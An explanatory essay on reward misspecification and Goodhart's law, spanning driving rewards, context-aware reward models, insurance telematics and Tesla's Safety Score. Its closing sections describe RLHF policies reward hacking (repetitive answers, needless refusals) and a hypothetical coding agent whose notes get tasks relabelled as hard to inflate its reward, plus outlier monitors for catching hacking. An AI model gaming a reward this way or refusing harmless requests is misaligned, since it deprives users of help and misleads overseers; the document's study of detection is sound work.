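A self-driving car's planner also needs a score to choose between braking, swerving and driving on. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving systems by reinforcement learning. In 13 of them, the reward encouraged habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of measuring only the results. These habits can be wrong in particular situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

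A penalty for hard braking has the same flaw. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found such a penalty in two of the papers they examined for *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, and warned that it could conflict with safety. Suppose a reward takes off 1 point for a hard brake and 100 for a collision. The planner will brake hard only if that cuts the chance of a collision by more than 1 percentage point, although most passengers would surely accept a jolt to avoid a smaller risk.

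Abouelazm and colleagues recommend penalising the danger itself, for instance through the time left before a collision at current speeds. One version subtracts 1 divided by that time in seconds whenever the time falls below a threshold, such as 4 seconds. A car 2 seconds from a collision then loses 0.5 points, and a car half a second away loses 2. Braking hard therefore improves the score when there is something to avoid. The review also found that many rewards set a fixed target speed, often the speed limit, whatever the traffic or weather.

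Knox and colleagues point out that the right reward can differ between regions with different driving cultures. They describe two solutions, writing many reward functions or writing one that takes the context as an input. Engineers at Volkswagen tried both. In *Driving with Style* (2019), they learned separate reward functions for different driving environments from recordings of human drivers. In *Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019), they trained a neural network to produce a new set of reward weights each time the car replanned.

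The planner in the second system generates many possible manoeuvres and measures 15 features of each, including acceleration, distance from the centre line and closeness to the kerb. The network uses these manoeuvres to infer the car's situation and set a weight for each feature in the next plan. Keeping to the centre line, for example, matters more on a straight road than in a bend. The network is trained to set weights that make the planner more likely to select the manoeuvres closest to the human driver's path. The system averages the weights over several recent plans so that the driving style doesn't change abruptly.

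Rosbach and colleagues tested the system on recordings from Hamburg. In sharp turns, and when stopping and turning at traffic lights, its chosen path was on average 21% closer to the human driver's than the path chosen by a method that blends a few fixed reward functions. The system roughly matched or beat reward functions tuned for one known situation, except in plain lane following, where it did worse than both alternatives. This was probably because its weights kept varying when a fixed set would have been enough.

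The test measured similarity to a human driver, not safety, and it did not include predictions of what other road users would do. A follow-up, *Planning on the fast lane* (2020), extended the approach to interactions with moving vehicles.

Newer systems use models that can interpret images and text. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) argues that fixed descriptions of good and bad driving can't capture where a pedestrian is heading. It uses a large model to reason about the scene, but only in safety-critical moments, because the reasoning is slow. *DriveMind* (2025) rewrites its descriptions of the current hazard and the desired outcome only when a scene differs significantly from past experience. Both save computation, but if the trigger misses an unusual scene, the car keeps using a reward meant for ordinary scenes.

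*DriveReward* (2026) combines driving scores and reward models most directly. Its reward model, which has about a billion parameters, takes front-camera images and written instructions, and outputs its reasoning as it evaluates a planned path. The model might not use the images, just as a language reward model might not use the prompt, so it would need the same reversal tests.

### Fixed preferences, changing importance

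A network that can change every weight in every situation has a lot to learn. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) reduces the task by assuming that people's preferences stay the same and that context changes only how much each feature matters. In the paper's example, a kitchen robot's arm can pass right over the stove when it is off but should keep further away as it heats up. The owner values safety over speed throughout, but distance from the stove affects safety only when the stove is hot.

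Their model has two layers:

R(s) = θ1 × φ′1(s) + θ2 × φ′2(s) + …

Here, s is the full state of the scene, including the robot's position and the stove's heat. Each φ′ is a "calibrated feature" that converts a plain measurement, such as distance from the stove, into a value between 0 and 1 for how well the robot respects that feature in this context. When the stove is cold, every distance should get the same value. The weights θ represent the owner's preferences and don't depend on context.

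This structure can reverse a ranking without changing any weight. In an invented driving example, smoothness has a weight of 1 and keeping clear of people has a weight of 100. On an empty road, every action gets full marks for keeping clear of people.

| | Brake hard | Drive on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty road | 0 + 100 = 100 | 1 + 100 = 101 |
| Child in the road | 0 + 100 = 100 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learn the calibrated features by asking people about one feature at a time. A person sees two scenes, perhaps one with an empty mug near a laptop and one with a full mug near it, and says which better respects the distance from the laptop. The person can also call the scenes equal, which is how the robot learns that distance from a cold stove doesn't matter. The researchers then set the weights θ using ordinary preference questions about which of two scenes is better overall.

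Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. The experiments covered three tasks in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The main alternative learned a shared representation from ordinary preference questions about up to 50 tasks. After five preference questions on a new task, the new method predicted 75% to 86% of preferences correctly when one feature depended on context, compared with 65% to 74% for the best alternative. When all three features depended on context, the new method predicted 79% to 81% correctly and the best alternative 71% to 75%.

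According to the abstract, the method needs a tenth as many preference queries for the same accuracy. That figure excludes the preparation, in which each method received 100 questions, or 300 when all three features depended on context. If a new task then takes 5 questions with one method and 50 with the other, the totals for the first task are 105 and 150, a saving of 30%. The saving grows when the robot can reuse the calibrated features. After 20 tasks, the totals would be 200 and 1,100.

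Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also built each simulated user's true preferences in the form the method assumes, a weighted sum of calibrated features. Real preferences may not fit that form. In the experiments with one context-dependent feature, the researchers also specified which feature it was.

In a small study with encouraging results, 12 people each answered 100 questions about each of two features, then rated from 4 to 28 how well the learned relationships matched their preferences. The average rating was 12.3 for the plain feature, 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. These ratings show that people could teach the features, but not that a robot would behave better as a result.

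The 12 participants disagreed about how a stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from it. Seven gave the general rule that the robot's hand should stay further from a hotter stove. One wanted the same distance regardless of heat, and another made an exception for when the robot was holding a spatula. A single set of context rules would have been wrong for several of them.

The method failed in simulation when important contexts were rare. It didn't learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. In the simulated preferences, distance was irrelevant only when the heat was exactly zero, but the experiment drew the heat at random from a continuous range between 0 and 1, so the robot would almost never have been asked about a cold stove. A developer who samples prompts at random could miss a rare emergency in the same way.

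### Training language reward models on reversals

For language models, Pitis and colleagues had already argued in 2024 for identifying the context first and then judging the responses within it. In their datasets of reversed preferences, the better response changes with the context, which is stated as either a criterion or a scenario. In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response emphasises nutrition and history, and the other emphasises economics. The first is better for a student's nutrition project, and the second for a business competition.

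People agreed with the datasets' labels in 97 of 100 sampled cases with criteria and 95 of 100 with scenarios. Pitis and colleagues then trained an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples from these datasets and an ordinary preference dataset. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after this training, with the context supplied both times.

| Test data | Before | After |
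| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversals, context given as a criterion | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversals, context given as a scenario | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench, another team's context-dependent data | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| RewardBench, with added context | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, with context guessed by GPT-4 | 79.3% | 78.1% |

The gains are largest on data made the same way as the training examples. The improvement of almost 11 points on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that the model learned something general about using context. About half of the improvement on RewardBench also appeared without added context, so that improvement came partly from the extra training.

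The Chatbot Arena result depends on the quality of the context. Training didn't help when GPT-4 guessed the context from the prompt and the two responses, but accuracy rose from 85.9% to 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which response the person had chosen. This suggests that a better description of what the person wanted would be valuable, though it isn't a fair test of prediction because the context could give away the answer.

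Even the trained model sometimes failed to follow its instructions. Pitis and colleagues added a criterion asking for bad examples, which should have made the model favour the response people had rejected. In 52% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, it still favoured the response people had chosen, down from 65% before training. These models date from 2024, but Zhou and Li's results from 2026 suggest the problem has persisted.

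Mao and colleagues added reversed length instructions to their training data but saw no such gain, possibly because those instructions were less varied. A model can handle a request for a short answer by learning a single rule about length, while the pizza example and thousands like it each require the model to consider different features. No experiment has compared the two kinds of data directly.

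### Inferring the context from past choices

Sometimes the missing context is who the user is, which their past choices can partly reveal. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses on behalf of each. GPT-4 Turbo then inferred a profile from some of those choices, and the trained reward model used it to predict others. Accuracy averaged 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the real profile. Real people's choices are probably less consistent than those GPT-4 Turbo made from a written profile.

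Sun and colleagues skip the written profile. Their method, in-context reward adaptation, has a transformer predict a person's next choice directly from earlier ones, without retraining. To make use of response times as well, they rely on a model of decision-making in which

reward gap = average choice / (2 × average response time)

where a choice counts as 1 for one response and −1 for the other. If the gap is 4, people pick the better response 98% of the time, and if it is 8, more than 99.9% of the time. Those rates are hard to tell apart with a few examples. But the average response time halves, which makes the stronger preference much easier to detect.

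In simulations with people unlike those in the training data, response times raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model from 69% to 88%. For people like those in the training data, accuracy fell slightly, from 93% to 91%. Sun and colleagues also used records of 42 people choosing between gambles over snacks. With 16 example choices from an unfamiliar group, accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and with four it rose from 58% to 61%.

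Response time would be harder to interpret when someone compares two long answers from a language model, because most of that time is spent reading. The method also adapts to a person rather than to a situation. A developer could supply examples of good choices from one kind of situation, such as medical emergencies, but these experiments don't test that.

### What to collect, and what it costs

If nothing in the input shows that the user is a nurse, the developer has to record that fact or infer it. Recording it is the most direct solution, but it raises privacy concerns, and the fact must be available whenever the model scores a response, not only in training.

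A wrong context field can be worse than none. Suppose 80% of users are patients who need a plain answer and 20% are clinicians who need a technical one. A score that always favours the plain answer is right 80% of the time. A score that relies on a profession field is right 90% of the time if the field is wrong for 10% of each group, but only 75% of the time if it is wrong for 25%. A reward model trained on equally unreliable fields could learn to give them less weight. The danger is greatest when the fields are accurate in training but unreliable in deployment.

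Developers can also ask annotators to state what they assumed. Pitis and colleagues report that annotators agree on only about 65% of ordinary comparisons, and suggest that some of the annotation budget would be better spent on describing the context. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea by asking people which features had decided their choice. The researchers treated any feature a person left out as irrelevant and swapped its values between the two options to create new training examples. If a person mentions two of six features, one comparison can become as many as 16.

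In a study with 36 people choosing between imaginary mushrooms, asking people to explain their choices produced more accurate reward models than simple comparisons did. The people who gave explanations didn't take significantly longer or report more frustration, but with 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The participants also knew their reasons, because the researchers had given them a scoring rule to apply. An annotator who assumes that the user is an adult may not think to mention it, and the method would then treat age as irrelevant.

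Reversal pairs are the better remedy when the context is in the input but the reward model ignores it. A language model can write them cheaply, as GPT-4 Turbo did for Pitis and colleagues, but experts need to check at least a sample. The reward model may still learn only the kinds of reversal that the writer thought of.

Written criteria need the least new data, and the model doesn't have to infer what a situation implies. GPT-4 Turbo ranked 90% of the reversal pairs correctly when given a criterion, but only 75% when given a scenario. But someone has to write the criteria and choose the right one for each prompt. A criterion that prescribes a behaviour, such as "keep answers short in an emergency", can backfire like the penalty for changing lanes. It is safer to describe the result, as in "the user can act on the answer within a minute".

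All of these approaches run short of data as the number of contexts grows. Five kinds of user, four purposes and three levels of urgency make 60 combinations. A dataset of 30,000 comparisons would average 500 for each, but a combination that accounts for one prompt in a thousand would get about 30. A preference rate estimated from 30 comparisons has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

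Learning a separate adjustment for each user type, purpose and level of urgency would require 12 adjustments instead of 60. But separate adjustments can't capture exceptions that depend on a combination, like the participant's rule about a hot stove and a spatula. A developer could start with the 12, then collect extra comparisons for the few combinations where experts expect the better answer to change and a mistake would do serious harm.

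## What happens when drivers or models are rewarded on the score

Insurers and developers usually reward drivers or models for improving their scores. The reward changes the behaviour being scored, so a score that used to predict crashes or good answers may stop predicting them. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

Suppose a driver brakes hard 100 times a year, 10 times for a real hazard and 90 times because she follows too closely. To earn a discount, she cuts the total to 79. The insurer records the same total whether she does this by leaving a longer gap or by braking more gently. If she leaves a longer gap, she will probably crash less. If she instead brakes more gently on a random 21 of the 100 occasions, about two of them will be real hazards. If one in 50 gentler stops for a real hazard ends in a collision, she will have about 0.04 extra crashes a year, a 40% increase for someone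 who used to crash once a decade.

### Monitored drivers brake less

*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) studied about 40,500 customers who let a major US insurer monitor their driving for up to 26 weeks. A device in the car beeped at every hard brake, and the customers earned a permanent discount averaging 12%. Daily hard braking fell by 21% over the six months, mostly in the first six weeks. Mileage did not change significantly.

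The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its main model, which compares drivers with their own first week, gives a fall of 0.61 hard brakes a day. That is 21% only if drivers started at about 2.9 a day, but the paper reports first-week averages of about 4 for each age group and 5.5 for all drivers. If they started at 4, the fall would be 15%.

The study also has no data from before the monitoring, so it understates the effect if drivers were already driving more carefully in the first week. It had no unmonitored control group either, so something other than the programme could have caused part of the fall. Drivers do seem to have responded to the financial incentive. Driving scores improved by 5.7 points in the four states with no-fault insurance, where premiums averaged $131 a month, and by 4.6 points elsewhere, where they averaged $102.

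A randomised trial gives better evidence that rewards change braking. Insurance programmes are hard to evaluate because they monitor only people who opt in (American motoring organisation AAA, 2025), so the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) commissioned a trial of a driving app. More than 1,400 people took part in four groups for 12 weeks, and every group except the control group could earn bonuses for safe driving (Carrier Management, 2025). AAA reports that hard braking fell by up to 21%, rapid acceleration by up to 25% and speeding by up to 13%. These figures presumably come from the most successful group, so the average effect was probably smaller.

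### Whether crashes fall too

Soleymanian and colleagues had no claims data, so their study can't show whether the drivers crashed less. Their closest substitute was the insurer's traditional risk score, which depends partly on past claims. At renewal, this score had improved by 3.7 points for monitored customers and 1.5 points for the others. But an extra year of driving history also improves the score, especially for young drivers, and the monitored customers were about nine years younger on average.

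In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2019) did have claims data from more than a million drivers at a major US insurer with a similar programme. They compared monitored drivers' claims during and after the monitoring period, then subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same time. Monitored drivers were about 30% safer during monitoring than after it. The study counted only liability claims from accidents involving at least two parties, which are harder to leave unreported than damage to one's own car.

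This suggests that the drivers did more than learn to raise their scores. It doesn't show that gentler braking was the reason, because the insurer's score combined several behaviours. A simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers would have exaggerated the benefit, because the change in behaviour explained only 64% of the gap in risk. The rest came from safer drivers choosing to take part.

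Drivers with worse scores also had more claims in later periods, even after Jin and Vasserman accounted for the insurer's usual rating factors. So the score still predicted risk when drivers were rewarded on it, though the reward may have weakened the link.

Few studies are large enough to detect a change in claims. The average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data had 0.05 liability claims every six months. At that rate, the 1,400 people in the AAA trial would have had about 32 claims in 12 weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall in claims, a study would need about 3,000 drivers in each of two groups, followed for six months.

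### Whether the gains last

Some of the benefit in Jin and Vasserman's study disappeared when the monitoring stopped. *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), an NBER summary of their work, describes the 30% as a comparison with later periods, which means claims rose once the discount was settled. The study did not observe the same drivers before monitoring, so it can't show whether they fully returned to their old habits.

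Kontaxi and Yannis, in *Understanding Behavioral Relapse in Driving*, followed 31 drivers before, during and after a period of feedback from a phone app.

| | Before | During feedback | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh brakes per 100 km | 16.9 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
| Harsh accelerations per 100 km | 6.7 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Share of driving spent speeding | 5.4% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Share of driving spent using a phone | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.3% |

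Harsh braking returned almost to its old level, while speeding and phone use stayed well below theirs. One possible reason is that drivers can decide to put the phone away, but how often they brake hard also depends on other traffic. However, the experiment ran from July 2019 to March 2021, and Kontaxi and Yannis did not adjust for traffic, which the pandemic changed greatly.

The AAA trial was more encouraging. Its participants generally continued to drive more safely for six weeks without feedback or bonuses, though that is a short test. Reducing phone use may not require a continuing reward. Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, found that phone use did not respond to changes in insurance coverage, but that a single text-message warning led to a lasting reduction.

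### What a hard brake costs a Tesla driver

Because Tesla publishes its formula, a driver can calculate how much a single hard brake lowers the score. Suppose version 3.0 still measures hard braking as a share of braking time, and a driver with no other faults makes one hard stop lasting 2 seconds. On a city day with 200 seconds of braking, the stop is 1% of the total and takes 4.9 points off that day's score. On a motorway day with 40 seconds of braking, it is 5% and takes off 41 points. The main score averages up to 30 days, so over a full 30 days of equal mileage, the city stop would lower it by about 0.2 points and the motorway stop by about 1.4.

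The same stop therefore takes eight times as many points off the score on the motorway day, whether the driver was tailgating or avoiding a child. The penalty also grows with each fault, because the formula multiplies its factors. A driver whose hard braking is already at 3% would lose 9.7 points if it rose to 4%. But version 2.2 caps hard braking at 5.2%, and once a driver has passed a cap like this, more of the same fault doesn't lower that day's score any further.

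The penalty for hard braking has changed between versions. The table shows the effect of the first percentage point for a driver with no other faults, calculated from Tesla's published formulas.

| Version | Increase in predicted collisions | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First release | 13% | 2.0 |
| 2.1 | 18% | 2.6 |
| 2.2 | 24% | 5.2 |
| 3.0 | 26% | 4.9 |

The points lost doubled between versions 2.1 and 2.2, but the estimated effect on collisions rose much less. Most of the doubling came from a change in how Tesla converts predicted collisions into points. Version 2.2 also dropped forward-collision warnings from the formula, and some of their weight may have shifted to hard braking.

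The first release, described in Tesla's *Safety Score Beta*, had no exemption for hard braking at yellow lights, so drivers could protect their score by going through the light instead. Tesla had added the exemption by version 2.1.

Version 3.0 introduced a different way to gain points. Tesla now shows a combined score in which every mile driven with FSD (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, counts as a perfect 100. A driver who scores 80 without the system and uses it for half their miles gets 90, without driving any better. That is fair if the system is as safe as a faultless driver, but every mile gets 100 whether or not it is. Hard braking doesn't count while the system is on or for five seconds afterwards. This protects a driver who takes over to avoid a crash, but it would also help one who switched the system on before a difficult junction to keep hard braking out of their score.

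There is anecdotal evidence that drivers think this way. In CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021), a driver with a score of 99 after a week and a half described obsessing over braking and over whether to turn on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, at different points on a route. This is only one account, and worrying about braking doesn't show that a driver would fail to brake in an emergency. The studies of monitored drivers can't show how common such failures are, because a count of hard brakes leaves out the ones a driver should have made but didn't.

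### How a policy exploits a context-blind reward

A policy in training writes thousands of responses, so it gets far more practice at improving its score than a driver does.

The reward model in the earlier example looks only at length, so it always scores the longer response about 1.4 points higher, even though 20% of prompts call for the shorter one. Suppose a policy is trained on this score, and that before training it correctly writes a long answer to 70% of the prompts that need one and a short answer to 95% of the others. The formula for the best possible policy then gives the results below, where a smaller β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. The average reward counts 1.4 points for a long answer and 0 for a short one.

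| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| Right length, prompts needing a long answer | 70% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Right length, prompts needing a short answer | 95% | 83% | 54% | 2% |
| Right length, all prompts | 75% | 89% | 89% | 80% |

The average reward rises throughout training, but the share of answers with the right length rises and then falls. Even with the weakest penalty, the policy does better overall than before training, although it now gets almost every short-answer prompt wrong. A developer who looked only at averages could conclude the training had worked.

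*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rise and fall in real training. Policies usually improve at first, then start to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. Typical results are repetitive answers and excessive caution. One would expect a context-blind reward to encourage such caution, because a refusal that suits a dangerous request also scores well on a harmless one.

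Li and colleagues got shorter responses after correcting a reward model for length bias, which also suggests that policies pick up such habits. A more direct test would count long answers and refusals on prompts that don't call for them, before and after training.

### Detecting hacked responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues try to prevent and detect reward hacking. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each input into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training rewards the model for keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalises it for keeping anything else. In this compressed form, responses that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked lay far from the responses the policy produced before reinforcement learning. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets.

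The method measures how far a response is from normal with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the compressed response, μ is the average of the normal responses, and Σ describes how much their features vary and how they vary together. A deviation counts for more on a feature that normally varies little. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a response 2 units from average on only the first has a distance of 1, while a response 2 units from average on only the second has a distance of 4.

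If the normal responses follow a bell curve, the squared distance has a known distribution, so each response gets a p-value. Miao and colleagues suggest flagging responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01 and tracking the flagged share during training. With two features, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of about 3, so the method would flag only the second response. About 1% of normal responses will be flagged too, so a flagged share of 1% is expected, but a rise to 10% would be a warning sign.

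They also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward, which discourages the policy from writing unusual responses. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred a Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM 58.5% of the time and one trained with a standard reward model 13.9% of the time, with the rest ties. Adding the distance penalty made less difference, as the resulting policy won 28.2% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 24.2%. Because GPT-4 both labelled the hacked responses and judged the results, these tests could miss a bias that it shares with the reward model.

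This method is better at catching strange responses than ordinary ones that don't fit the prompt. A fluent 500-word answer may look normal among the policy's earlier responses, even if the user asked for one sentence. The method can also flag a good answer because it is unusual. Comparing each response only with normal responses to similar prompts might catch more context errors, but this is an inference that developers would need to test.

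### Checks after deployment

An insurer or developer needs at least one measure of the outcome that is not used in the reward. An insurer can use claims. A developer of a language model could use expert ratings of a random sample of responses, or test whether the model's code still works a month later. If the developer starts training on the expert ratings, the model may learn to exploit them too, and the developer will need a new measure.

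A random control group also helps. An insurer can monitor some drivers without rewarding them, and a developer can keep answering a small share of prompts with the earlier model. Without a control group, a mild winter or an easier mix of prompts can look like an improvement.

They should then track the score and the outcome separately in each context. In the length example, the warning sign is that the reward on short-answer prompts rises while the ratings for those prompts fall. About 100 rated short-answer responses from before training and 100 from after would detect a fall from 95% to 83% four times out of five. A random sample of all prompts would need to be five times as large to include that many. Claims are so rare that insurers may have to combine several years of data for each type of road.

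Correcting a score for context creates another risk, because a model can raise its score by changing the recorded context. Suppose a developer subtracts from each reward the average for that type of task, which is 8 for routine tasks and 4 for hard ones. A coding agent that earns 7 on a routine task gets −1 after the correction. If the agent's notes lead the system to record the task as hard, the agent gets +3 for the same work. Tesla drivers have a similar incentive to turn on FSD.

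The safest defence is to take the context from a source that the agent can't edit, such as the original request or a server log. The developer can also check whether training changes the share of tasks recorded as hard. If the share rises from 20% to 35% while the incoming requests stay the same, someone should read a sample of the relabelled tasks before training continues. An insurer can likewise check claims per mile with driver assistance switched on before giving those miles a perfect score.
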